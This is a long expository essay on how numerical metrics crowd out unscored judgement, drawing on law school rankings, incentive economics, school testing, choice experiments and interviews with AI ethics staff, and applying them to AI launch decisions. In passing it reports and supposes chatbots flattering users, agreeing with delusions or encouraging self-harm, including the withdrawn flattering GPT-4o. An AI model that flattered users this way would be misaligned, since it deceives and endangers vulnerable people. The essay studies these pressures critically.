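*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. Espeland and Sauder described the effects in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and in a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), for which they interviewed deans, other administrators and students more than 200 times. For most of that period, the magazine's formula gave 40% of the weight to reputation among academics, lawyers and judges, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' employment and 15% to resources.

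They identify two mechanisms of reactivity. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two schools are equally good, but chance puts one ten places higher in a ranking. Applicants with high test scores choose the higher-ranked school, which makes it more selective. The academics who fill in the reputation survey know little about most of the schools, so they may rely partly on last year's ranking. After a few years, the higher-ranked school really does have stronger students and a better reputation.

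The second mechanism is commensuration, which means measuring different things on the same scale. Once a law school that trains local public defenders is ranked against schools that send their graduates to Wall Street, people at the school come to see its mission as an explanation for a poor ranking.

Law schools moved money and effort towards what the U.S. News ranking formula counted. They gave more scholarships to applicants with high test scores and fewer to those who needed the money. They sent glossy brochures to the academics who voted on reputation. Careers staff told Espeland and Sauder that they now spent much of their time tracking down graduates to record who had jobs, time they had once spent advising students and talking to employers.

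Some schools also changed the figures without changing much else. They moved students with lower scores into part-time programmes, which were left out of the formula for many years, or admitted them as transfers in the second year, when their scores no longer counted. Some gave their unemployed graduates short-term jobs. Others asked professors to take leave in spring, because the magazine counted teaching staff in the autumn.

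Law school careers offices are the best parallel to harm assessment at an AI company. Advising a student is skilled work that can't be captured in a figure, and the same few staff had to do it while also compiling statistics. Their accounts fit the prediction that effort moves towards whatever an organisation scores, but they depend on what staff remembered and chose to tell. Nobody had logged their hours before 1990, and law schools also changed for other reasons, including rising tuition fees and a harder job market.

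In *Do Rankings Matter?*, Sauder and Lancaster (2006) used admissions data from 1996 to 2003, rather than people's memories, to see how a school's rank affected its next round of applications. A better rank brought more applications, including more from people with high test scores, and let the school admit a smaller share of applicants. A worse rank had the opposite effect. Because applicants responded to the ranking, deans had good reason to care about it even if they thought the formula was foolish. The data don't show what happened to teaching or advice.

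Although the deans had authority over their schools and many of them despised the ranking, they gave way to it because applicants, employers and university presidents all read it. A dean who ignored it would lose students to one who didn't. Even an AI executive who controls every launch decision could face similar pressure if customers and investors compare models by a few published scores.

In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop giving U.S. News their data, and dozens of others followed. Yale's dean said that the formula discouraged schools from supporting students who were poor or wanted to work in the public interest. In response, the magazine reduced the weight of its reputation surveys and gave full credit for public-service jobs funded by the schools, but it kept ranking every school using public information. Yale had held first place for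 three decades and could refuse with little risk of losing applicants, whereas a school in 90th place that withheld its data would have looked as if it had something to hide.

### Why rewarding one task can starve another

Espeland and Sauder's account depends largely on how people see their work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had earlier made a similar prediction without assuming that anyone's view of the work changes. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), they consider an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores but also has to encourage curiosity.

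Imagine an engineer at an AI company who divides her effort between measured work, *a*, and harm assessment, *b*. Effort costs her

½*a*² + ½*b*² + 0.5*ab*.

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the one before. The last term means that the more she does of one task, the more tiring an extra hour on the other becomes. The company pays her *r* for each unit of measured work and nothing for harm assessment, but she cares about harm, so each unit of *b* is worth 1 to her.

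She will do more of each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings. The cost of one more unit of measured work is *a* + 0.5*b*, and the cost of one more unit of harm assessment is *b* + 0.5*a*. So she chooses *a* and *b* such that

*a* + 0.5*b* = *r* and *b* + 0.5*a* = 1.

Solving the two equations gives *a* = (4*r* − 2)/3 and *b* = (4 − 2*r*)/3. The last two columns of the table show harm assessment when the term 0.5*ab* is replaced by zero, so that the tasks don't compete, or by −0.5*ab*, so that doing one makes the other easier.

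| Reward for measured work | Measured work, tasks compete | Harm assessment, tasks compete | Harm assessment, tasks independent | Harm assessment, tasks help each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

When the tasks compete, doubling the reward triples the measured work and reduces the harm assessment to zero. The engineer still cares about harm as much as before. Her total effort rises from 1.33 to 2, so a manager who checked only how hard she was working would see an improvement. The loss comes entirely from the tasks competing for her effort. When they are independent, the second equation is just *b* = 1, so her harm assessment stays at 1 however much the company rewards the other task.

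The higher reward may still benefit the company. In the competing case, each extra unit of measured work reduces harm assessment by half a unit, so the company gains output as long as a unit of harm assessment is worth less than two units of measured work. If it is worth three, the company loses by raising the reward, even before counting the engineer's extra effort. A company that can't measure harm assessment will find it hard to know whether it is gaining or losing.

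Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer should reward a measurable task less strongly when it competes with an important task that is hard to measure, and that a fixed salary is sometimes best. They also suggest giving the two kinds of task to different people, which is roughly what a company does when it sets up a separate ethics team. The engineers' bonuses then do not draw the team's effort away from its assessments. The model does not cover how the team gets anyone to read a finished assessment.

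The economists and the sociologists would predict different results if a company stopped paying bonuses for its metrics but kept displaying them on dashboards. In the economists' model, lowering the reward from 2 to 1 immediately returns harm assessment to 0.67. If Espeland and Stevens are right that a common metric also changes what people notice and consider legitimate to argue about, the recovery should be slower and less complete.

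### What testing did to other subjects in Chicago

Schools provide the best data for testing the model, because officials often attach consequences to some subjects and not others. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades also had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths or risk repeating the year.

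In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), the economist Brian Jacob compared Chicago pupils' scores with the city's earlier trend and with scores in other large Midwestern cities. Reading and maths scores rose sharply after the policy began. But younger pupils did no better than before on a separate state test that carried no consequences for them, and Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that much of the gain came from skills specific to the Chicago test and from greater effort on the day. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, which could exclude their scores, and held more pupils back before the grades in which the test decided promotion.

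Gains in reading and maths were roughly two to four times as large as gains in science and social studies, for which schools faced no penalty. Jacob concluded that teachers had shifted effort away from science and social studies. The model predicts a shift in that direction, but scores in those subjects still rose, whereas in the worked case above they would have fallen. Teachers may have worked harder overall, or pupils who read better may have understood more of the science test. Science was also tested, so neglecting it would have had some visible effect on scores, which would not be true if a teacher stopped noticing that a child was unhappy.

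A few teachers went further and cheated. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for suspicious runs of identical answers and for classes whose scores rose sharply one year and fell sharply the next. They estimated that a teacher or administrator had cheated in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and found that cheating became more common when the stakes rose.

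Later work supports the model more firmly on teaching time than on results. *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices* (Dee, Jacob and Schwartz, 2013) examines No Child Left Behind, the federal law that extended this kind of testing to the whole country. Teachers' answers to national surveys indicated that total teaching time in the main subjects had not changed, but that schools had moved some of it from science and social studies to reading.

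Other researchers found that subjects without stakes can benefit. Winters, Trivitt and Greene (2010) compared Florida schools that narrowly received a failing grade with schools that narrowly avoided one. Pupils at the failing schools improved in science as well, which did not count towards the grade. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, ran a randomised trial in several hundred rural schools in India, paying some teachers a bonus for better results in maths and language. After two years their pupils were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which carried no bonus.

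The Indian result looks like the last column of the table. A teacher who turns up more often and teaches children to read helps them in every subject. Teachers in these schools were also frequently absent, so there was probably a good deal of unused teaching time to fill. The competing column is a better guide to schools whose timetables are already full.

### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

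The last week before a launch at an AI company resembles the full timetable. An engineer who spends Thursday writing up a worry about lonely users can't spend it on the coding score her manager will ask about on Friday. The model predicts less harm assessment as the reward for the score rises, provided that her pay or promotion depends on the score. Performance goals at technology companies often work this way, and staff have described the effect to interviewers.

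Rewarding people for building some safety tests could also increase unscored harm assessment. To build an automated test for deception, someone has to read hundreds of conversations and decide which replies were deceptive. She may notice a harm that nobody had asked about, such as a model agreeing with a user's delusion. This benefit would shrink once the test was finished and ran without her, so a company might do more harm assessment in the year it introduces a metric and less in the years after.

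Law school deans faced a ranking formula that a magazine had written, while an AI company picks most of its own launch metrics and can change how it uses them in launch decisions, as OpenAI did when it promised to let problems with deception and hallucination block a launch. Executives who want to relieve the pressure can therefore do so more easily than deans could. They have less control over public leaderboards and benchmarks, which customers use much as applicants use the law school ranking. An executive who delays a model over an unscored concern knows that competitors will still publish their scores on schedule.

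Orme Dam is the hardest case to apply to AI companies. The Yavapai knew about the dam for decades, could read the government's analysis before the decision, and had allies who could go to court. The planners also had to compare several sites, so rejecting one still left Phoenix with a dam. A company typically considers a single candidate model, in private, for a few weeks. The people the model will affect can't object before the launch because they don't know what is in it. But a company can withdraw a model within days, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which nobody can do with a reservoir. A manager may reasonably demand less certainty before a launch she can reverse, although withdrawal doesn't help a user who has already acted on bad advice.

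In each of these settings, a dam, a school's applicants or a teacher's job depended on the number, so people had good reasons to follow it whether or not they found it more persuasive than words. Fieldwork of this kind can't separate the influence of those consequences from the influence of the number itself. That would require an experiment that gives people the same facts, once in figures and once in words, with the same stakes each time.

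## Experiments on choices in which only some facts are numbers

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, ran 21 experiments of this kind with more than 23,000 participants. In nearly all of them, people weighed options that were better on one attribute and worse on another, such as a cheaper hotel and a better one. The researchers randomly assigned which attribute each person saw as a number, and showed the other as words, icons or a partly filled bar. They preregistered every experiment, recording their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data.

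They count 20 of the experiments as showing quantification fixation, a tendency to favour the option with the better number, though one of the 20 fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The remaining experiment tested a possible explanation.

### A choice between two hotels

In the first experiment, 1,000 people imagined booking a hotel for a holiday. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had a rating of 5.0, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had a rating of 3.0. Half of the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of five cash symbols, with four filled in for Luxe and one for Milton. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Everyone knew that prices on the website ran from $100 to $500, so they could work out that each cash symbol stood for about $100.

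When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% of people chose Luxe, the better and more expensive hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers. The two groups otherwise differed only by chance, so the format must have determined the choice of at least 18 or 19% of people. People were more likely to choose the hotel that did better on whichever attribute was given as a number, so the numbers did not make them more extravagant or more thrifty in general.

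This is narrower than commensuration as Espeland and Stevens define it, because no one converted star ratings into dollars. The number only made it easier to see how far apart the hotels were on one attribute, and participants still had to decide how much a better rating was worth to them. The experiments therefore test only the theory's claim that people give more weight to a difference when they see it in figures.

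### Jobs, charities and parks

The table lists the main experiments. Each row shows how many people chose one of the two options when its stronger attribute was the one given as a number, and how many chose it when its weaker attribute was.

| Choice | Option | Stronger attribute as a number | Weaker attribute as a number | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated, dearer | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
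| Summer intern | Better management grade, worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Promotion | Likelier to advance, likelier to leave | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Hiring for real pay | Better at a maths game, worse at an angles game | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Donation, in person | Better finances, worse culture | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
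| Donation, national sample | Better finances, worse culture | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |
| Public park | More benefit, less efficient | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 |

In the hiring experiment, participants picked a real person who had already played three games. They saw the candidates' scores in the maths game and the angles game, and earned five cents for each question their choice had answered correctly in the third game, a trivia quiz. Maths scores predicted trivia scores better than angles scores did. People who saw the angles scores as numbers therefore chose worse and earned about 6% less, an average of 26 cents instead of 28. The fixation did not hurt people who saw the maths scores as numbers, because it led them to rely on the more useful evidence. A launch metric that tracks harm well could help a committee in the same way.

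The donation experiments also had real consequences, because the researchers gave a dollar to whichever of two environmental charities each participant chose. They then tried the same choice on Facebook and Instagram, where users who didn't know they were in an experiment voted on which charity should receive $1,000. The gap was 12.7 points, but only 236 people voted, and the researchers had wanted 1,000. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time, so this result is weak on its own.

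### What people chose when both facts had the same format

A gap between two groups doesn't show which group the format influenced. To find out, Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying at the company. The other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. Some participants saw one attribute as a number and the other in words, while others saw both in the same format. Anyone who saw words also got a key explaining, for example, that "almost certain" meant 95%.

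People chose the engineer who was more likely to advance 32.7% of the time when everything was in words and 27.9% of the time when everything was in numbers, a difference small enough to be random. That share was 44.2% when only the chance of advancing was a number, and 21.8% when only the chance of staying was. Both mixed versions therefore moved people away from what they would otherwise have preferred, so some would remedy this by putting every attribute into words or every attribute into numbers.

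Launch documents usually resemble the mixed versions. A committee might receive a percentage showing a rise in user ratings and a paragraph describing a worry about lonely users. On this evidence, the committee would give the percentage more weight even if the paragraph described an equally large change.

### Why numbers are easier to compare

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to comparison fluency, which is how easy it is, and how easy it feels, to use information to judge differences. It is easy to see that 95% is 15 points more than 80%. It takes longer to say how far "almost certain" is from "a very good chance", even with a key. People may rely more on differences they find easier to judge.

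The researchers tested this by making the numbers awkward. In the public park experiment, 2,000 people chose between a park that scored 75 out of 100 for community benefit and 25 for efficiency, and one with the opposite scores. Half of them saw the numerical scores as 51/68 and 23/92, which are the same proportions. With scores out of 100, the more beneficial park did better when benefit was shown as a number, as the table shows. With the awkward fractions, that park received 72.7% of the choices when benefit was shown as a number and 78.4% when efficiency was. This reversal makes sense if a bar that is three-quarters full is easier to compare than 51/68.

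The reversal did not recur when the researchers repeated the experiment with scores of 90 and 75. The gap was about 34 points with easy numbers and about 25 with awkward ones, according to *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”*. Difficult arithmetic weakens quantification fixation but doesn't reliably remove it.

In two further experiments, participants rated how comfortable, confident and at ease they felt using each piece of information, and they gave the numbers higher ratings. When the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the effect fell from 29.5 points to 25.6 in one experiment and from 35.4 to 29.0 in the other, so these feelings accounted for less than a fifth of it. Even that may be an overestimate, because participants gave the ratings after choosing and may have given higher ratings to whatever they had relied on.

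The gap also depended on how comfortable people were with numbers. The 602 people in the nationally representative sample rated their comfort on a six-point scale and took a short test of numerical understanding. Each extra point of comfort widened the gap by about 10 points, while the test score made no detectable difference. People who felt comfortable with numbers but did badly on the test had a gap of about 42 points.

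Most engineers and executives at an AI company are presumably comfortable with numbers. If the pattern holds for them, they should be more prone to quantification fixation than the public, and their mathematical ability will not prevent this.

### Other explanations

To test whether people infer that an attribute is important because somebody measured it, the researchers showed 500 people a template for describing restaurants, with the values left blank. In the first version, cost would appear as a number and travel distance as a row of footprints. In the second, distance would appear as a number and cost as a row of cash symbols. Asked which mattered more, 72.4% of people chose cost in the first version and 76.4% in the second. When people had actually chosen between restaurants, the same change of format had shifted 26% of the choices.

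At an AI company, the fact that a problem has a metric may still be a sign of its importance. The formats in these experiments were assigned at random, but a company spends weeks building a test because somebody with a budget thinks the problem matters. A manager who infers the company's priorities from its metrics may well be right, though those priorities may be a poor guide to how serious a harm is.

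People's preference for numbers doesn't seem to depend on how precise the numbers look. When the researchers gave some participants a price range, such as $25 to $45, instead of a single figure of $35, the effect was almost the same size. It also appeared in the intern experiment, where people compared a letter grade with a band such as 93–97%, both familiar formats.

Most people read the bars and icons correctly. When the researchers asked participants to compare a difference between two numbers with the same difference between two bars, 77.6% correctly judged them equal, and making this comparison first did not reduce the effect. Participants remembered numbers only slightly better than icons, recalling 93.3% and 91.7% of them correctly. A gap of 27.6 points remained when participants had to look at the options for at least ten seconds, but this is little evidence of what a committee would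 do with an extra week.

Chang and colleagues did not establish whether people trust numbers more than words, or whether they think experts do. That leaves open much of what Espeland and Stevens call the authority of numbers.

### Treating the measure as the goal

A person with quantification fixation sees both attributes but gives too much weight to the one expressed as a number. Surrogation is the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. Suppose that executives want a chatbot to serve its users well and track the share of replies that get a thumbs-up. If they surrogate, they will take those ratings as proof that the chatbot serves people well, and a tester's report that it flatters people will seem irrelevant to them.

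The accounting researchers who coined the term suspected that pay makes surrogation worse. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, drew on the psychological finding that people often replace a hard question, such as whether a strategy is working, with an easier one, such as whether a score has gone up. In two experiments, they found more surrogation when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several. Several measures can give conflicting results, which may remind people that none of them is the goal itself.

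Taking part in choosing the strategy also reduced surrogation in Choi, Hecht and Tayler's *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013). Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no such effect, which surprised the researchers. At an AI company, then, inviting engineers to discuss what a metric is for may do little unless they also help decide the company's goals.

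Surrogation is hard to tell from ordinary self-interest when pay is involved. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 people online to play the manager of a city's water plant. They chose among nine ways of treating the water that traded savings against water quality, all within permitted limits. Half received fixed pay and half a bonus of 20% of the savings. The average choice was 6.98 with the bonus and 4.56 without it, on a scale where higher numbers indicated more surrogation.

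But people with the bonus earned more by saving more. They may have known that cheap water treatment wasn't the same as good water treatment and chosen it for the money. Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict this even if nobody confused the measure with the goal. The participants also saw the loss of quality as a figure, so putting a number on a harm did not stop them from accepting it when their pay depended on a different number.

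Akinyele also varied what participants were told about the city council. Half read that it took account of a consultant's warnings about quality, and half read that it pursued savings regardless. The two groups' average choices were 5.58 and 6.03 respectively, too close to rule out chance. With only 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from a culture of heeding warnings.

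The experiment in *Surrogation* gives better evidence of a change in thinking, because the presence of a measure led people to treat it as the goal itself even when their pay did not depend on it. If the result carries over to companies, a company that stopped paying bonuses for a metric but left it on the dashboard would remove only part of the distortion. That would favour the sociologists' prediction over the economists'.

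Part of the reason may be that a measure is easier to picture than a goal. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, researchers scanned people's brains while they read phrases naming measures or goals. Regions that respond more strongly to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more strongly to the measures. "Thumbs-up rate" is more concrete than "good for users", so it may be easier to picture whatever the company's incentives.

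Written explanations can reduce the problem. Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* describes a 2019 experiment by Jeremiah Bentley on narrative reporting, in which people explain the decisions behind their figures. Narrative reporting made participants less likely to raise a measure without improving the performance it stood for. A support worker, for example, might close more tickets without solving more problems. In the experiment the explanation accompanied the figure, whereas an ethics memo at a launch meeting often comes from a different team and is weighed against the figures.

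### How far the results carry over to a launch meeting

The experiments help test the rival explanation that ethics staff lose because they lack authority. Chang and colleagues' participants each decided alone, with no superior to persuade and no career at stake, yet they still gave less weight to the attribute without a number. Low rank is therefore not necessary for the effect, although inside a company it may matter far more than whether information is numerical.

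Most of the participants were online workers who earned about 32 cents for a two-minute survey. Professionals with more at stake might behave differently, but some evidence suggests that they share the tendency. In a doctoral dissertation, *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks*, Mocadlo gave auditors an objective task and a subjective one to finish within a single time limit. They tended to put the objective task first. Telling them that the subjective task carried a heightened risk did not detectably change this, so reminding busy staff that harm assessment matters may not be enough to protect it.

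*Students as Surrogates for Managers* repeated with students an experiment that other researchers had run on senior managers involved in financial reporting. The two groups' answers differed significantly but supported the same conclusion. By analogy, findings about the direction of quantification fixation may apply to executives better than findings about its size.

A launch decision may also involve only one candidate model, which the company either releases or holds back. Chang and colleagues tested a similar choice by showing each person a single hotel and asking whether they would book it. For Hotel Luxe, the format made a large difference: 72.4% booked it when its excellent rating was shown as a number, and 40.2% did when its high price was. For Hotel Milton, the corresponding figures were 49.6% and 45.4%, which is slightly against the prediction and could be chance. The effect therefore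 seems less dependable when people have no second option to compare. But a launch committee can usually compare the candidate with the previous model, and it sees most metrics as a rise or fall from that model.

The words in the experiments were also unusually bland. Participants read that a site had a "moderate" sustainability score, but they did not read about a particular person who was harmed. Psychologists have found that one victim's story can move people more than statistics about many victims. Even without numbers, an ethics team may hold a committee's attention better by describing what a chatbot wrote to a grieving widower than by reporting "moderate concern about dependence".

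Chang and colleagues suggest that the effect could disappear or reverse in moral decisions, where people may find it distasteful to rely on numbers, but none of their experiments tested this. This possibility could matter a good deal for a chatbot that imitates a dead child, and much less for a routine update whose harms the committee sees as one more aspect of quality.

### When a vague warning deserves less weight

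The experiments kept the information equal, or as nearly equal as the researchers could, but real warnings are often less informative than the metrics weighed against them. If a tester says only that a model feels wrong, a committee can't tell how often the problem occurs, how bad it is, or whether another tester would agree. The committee may be right to give that remark less weight than a well-designed safety test.

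How much less depends on how well such remarks separate harmful models from harmless ones. The example below uses invented figures and starts with 100 candidate models, 10 of which would cause serious harm.

| Evidence about a model | Harmful models with this evidence, of 10 | Harmless models with this evidence, of 90 | Chance that a model with this evidence is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| An easily worried tester is uneasy | 6 | 27 | 18% |
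| A more discerning tester is uneasy | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| The model fails a safety test | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Trial users rate the model highly | 9 | 86 | 9% |

The easily worried tester deserves less weight than the safety test, but her unease still raises the chance of harm from 10% to 18%. If a delay would prevent the harm, a company that minimises its expected losses should delay when the loss from the harm would be more than 5.5 times the loss from the delay. Without her remark, the threshold would be ten times. A committee that ignores the remark will therefore wrongly decide against a delay when the ratio is between 5.5 and ten.

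The high user ratings hardly change the estimate, however many people took part in the trial, because harmful models in this example please users almost as often as harmless ones. That is plausible for harms such as flattery. If the ratings and the tester's unease are independent within each group of models, the chance of harm given both is about 17%. A committee that lets good ratings cancel the tester's remark, as OpenAI arguably did with GPT-4o, mistakes a precise measure of popularity for precise evidence about harm.

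The two testers might have used exactly the same words, but their track records justify giving those words different weight. A company can only know those records if it keeps testers' remarks and later checks which models caused trouble. Without such records, an executive who discounts a tester's hunch is guessing as much as the tester is.

An assessment without a score can still be specific. A tester could write that the model agreed with her every time she claimed that her sister was plotting against her, and that it suggested cutting off contact. Colleagues can check this evidence even though it contains no rate. A committee that asks for an example before a percentage may quickly find out whether a hunch deserves attention.

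Vagueness can't explain quantification fixation in the experiments, because the effect persisted when participants had a key that gave every word an exact value. In a real launch meeting, a warning might lose weight both because it is vague and because it is in words. To separate these effects, a researcher could give experienced reviewers the same launch documents with one finding written either as "14 of the 20 testers found the model too flattering" or as "most of the testers found the model too flattering", with a note that "most" meant 14 of 20. Any difference in their decisions would be due to the format alone.

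## What ethics and safety staff report from inside companies

Inside a company, a harm assessment competes with deadlines, revenue targets and people's careers, all of which an experiment on the format of facts can hold constant. Two interview studies describe that competition in the most detail. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 ethics staff at eight companies in the United States between February and July 2023. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell technology to businesses.

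Neither team watched a launch decision. Ali and colleagues also spent about 40 hours observing, but at public talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have had more complaints than their colleagues or felt more secure in their jobs. These two biases would skew the findings in opposite directions, and nobody knows which was stronger.

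### Company goals and the demand for proof

Many technology companies have a "North Star" metric, a single measure of company-wide success such as monthly users. Each team has smaller metrics that should contribute to it, often with quarterly targets. Ali and colleagues concluded that companies were likely to judge people by their contribution to these metrics. An engineer who delayed a launch to investigate a possible harm could therefore hurt her chances of promotion, as Holmström and Milgrom's model of rewarded and unrewarded tasks would predict.

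A respondent the study calls Dave worked in trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse and harmful content. He said quarterly goals got in the way no matter how much people wanted to do a good job. Someone had advised him early on that everything would change if he could get the chief executive to make ethics or fairness one of the North Star metrics. Some of that change would come from the chief executive's authority, though, and an order might have worked without a metric.

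Product teams often assumed that making a model fairer would make it less accurate or cost revenue. Dave often heard this worry but did not find that ethics recommendations made models worse in practice. Ethics staff still had to spend time calming these fears before they could discuss the harm.

A doctoral student whom the study calls James interned at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to look for evidence that the platform caused harm in the outside world. The evidence had to prove that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by deliberately slowing activity on the platform. James saw no such evidence during his internship. The company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement.

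This standard would exclude many serious harms even if the data were perfect. Suppose a false rumour on the platform leads a crowd to wreck a man's shop. If he never used the platform and never sues, the company loses no money. An analyst could measure the damage exactly and still fail to show that slowing the rumour would have been profitable.

Ahlawat and colleagues also heard that product teams could describe a feature's expected benefits and timetable in detail, while ethics staff were warning about harms that might never happen or that would be spread thinly over many people. One respondent said that such a warning could not compete with a promise to add 20% to the company's main metric by the end of the third quarter. Ethics staff also struggled to demonstrate success, because harms they had prevented could not be counted.

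Managers have good reason to ask how likely a harm is, but a forecast that a feature will add 20% is also uncertain. One consultant complained to Ali and colleagues that investors fund products on the promise of speculative rewards. If executives accept an uncertain benefit that comes with a figure and dismiss an uncertain harm that doesn't, the theory of commensuration predicts this. The interviews can't rule out that executives simply care more about revenue than about harm. In either case, the companies heard these assessments but gave them less weight than other considerations, according to the people who lost the argument.

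### Concerns that staff never raise

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff narrowed their own requests because they expected product teams to refuse. One respondent had noticed that most product teams thought about ethics only at the end of development, and so concentrated on fixes that were still possible then and spent less time recommending expensive ones, such as collecting new data. A manager reading the recommendations would not see the ones the respondent had dropped.

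Fear also kept people quiet. A former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to argue loudly for slowing down. Dave had started the AI ethics work at an earlier employer and then left. He expected that sooner or later he would find a serious problem just before a launch and have to report it without any protection. Several respondents thought the risk was greatest for people from marginalised groups, who often felt most obliged to speak up.

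Fear and low expectations could silence staff even in a company with no metrics. A fixed list of checks more directly affects what people look for. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it, at companies, universities and government projects. One worked at a large social media platform that used AI to write comments under people's posts. His team of four divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed only those. An expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat any of them.

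A tester with such a word list can count failures quickly, but a comment that encourages a lonely teenager to stop eating might not contain any of the listed words. She would have to notice the harm herself and then persuade someone that dealing with it was part of her job. The lists came partly from government agencies, so these testers were adapting to regulation as well as to measurement.

### Findings that decision-makers may never see

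Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva, to learn how people outside the ethics teams saw those teams. He bristled at the suggestion that he might have consulted his company's fairness team. He said a small team could not audit every product, and each product team already had its own standards, launch reviews and "launch metrics". The existing metrics were part of the reason he saw no need for another team's judgement. He denied ever having noticed an ethical problem around a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

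The researchers then asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of an ethics team at their own company. Six replied, and only one had. Ten acquaintances are a poor sample, but managers who don't know the ethics team exists are unlikely to have read its memos.

Frequent reorganisations made this worse. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Ethics staff with little formal power relied on personal relationships, so a reorganisation could take away the only person who read their reports closely, whether or not those reports were scored.

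Respondents told Ahlawat and colleagues that senior leaders at companies with formal release reviews studied the documentation for some assessments in detail, asked about the criteria behind an evaluation and pointed out data that a team might have cherry-picked. But much of that documentation consisted of performance and fairness metrics, so the leaders' attention to it is weak evidence of how they treated the written parts.

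Neither study tracked who opened a particular memo. Many of Ahlawat and colleagues' respondents admitted that they knew little about how product teams made their final decisions, so they may not have been able to tell whether a manager had read and rejected an assessment or nobody had read it.

### How staff turn their judgement into metrics

When ethics staff recommended toolkits that compare a model's performance for different groups of people, engineers asked for a target. One respondent told Ali and colleagues that the engineers wanted to know whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. Often there was no legal standard and no clear answer. If a speech recognition system understands 95% of what one group says and 82% of what another says, the gap may be tolerable in a game but dangerous in an emergency call centre.

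The engineers' question was reasonable, since they needed to know when they could stop working on the problem. But once someone picks 80% as the passing score, the system in this example passes, and nobody has to discuss where the company will use it. The score then replaces the assessment, even if everyone involved meant well.

Ethics staff also built metrics on their own initiative. The teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied were small and had far more products to cover than people. They typically designed a metric for one product, tested it there, then packaged it so that other teams could use it without their help. One product manager had a five-year plan to extend the work from 20 high-priority products to every product team in the company. The need to cover more products is separate from the pressure to supply quantitative evidence that Ali and colleagues' respondents described,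 and it would exist even in a company that respected written judgement.

The metrics also had to be simple enough for busy engineers to use. One global company could divide its users into hundreds of subgroups, too many to compare at a glance, so the ethics team looked for summary figures. One such figure was the variance in performance across subgroups, which measures how widely the groups' results are spread. Suppose one version of a model works badly for Welsh speakers and another works equally badly for Somali speakers, with every other group unaffected. Both versions would have the same variance. A reviewer who saw only that figure could not tell which group the model served badly, or whether those people had any other way to get help.

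Some staff even changed how they described their purpose. One respondent, whom Ali and colleagues call Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff at several companies did the same. They also found staff presenting ethical concerns as legal risks and using public relations crises to win changes that product teams would otherwise have resisted. Some respondents talked about product quality as a tactic, but others believed that an ethical product and a good product were the same thing.

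These strategies worked best for harms that already mattered to the company. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance because improving such a small part of the platform would not help the product team meet its main goals. A product manager said fairness work had virtually no chance if neglecting it posed no near-term legal risk and doing it would significantly hurt the product. At another company, a team that had worked on explaining the platform's decisions to users moved to legal compliance, and one member felt they were now serving the business rather than its users.

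Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that a company can release. A narrower concern about quality or compliance replaces a wide concern about harm. But compliance often depends on rules rather than scores, so the narrowing doesn't require numbers. In any organisation, people with little power would probably adopt the goals of those with more power.

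The replacement was also incomplete. Staff still investigated new products individually, because an existing metric could easily miss a new kind of harm. When executives at one social media company wanted to reduce all political and civic content to make the platform more entertaining, an integrity team, which works against misinformation and similar abuses, objected that some of that content was valuable to society, a distinction that the company's measures of user experience did not capture.

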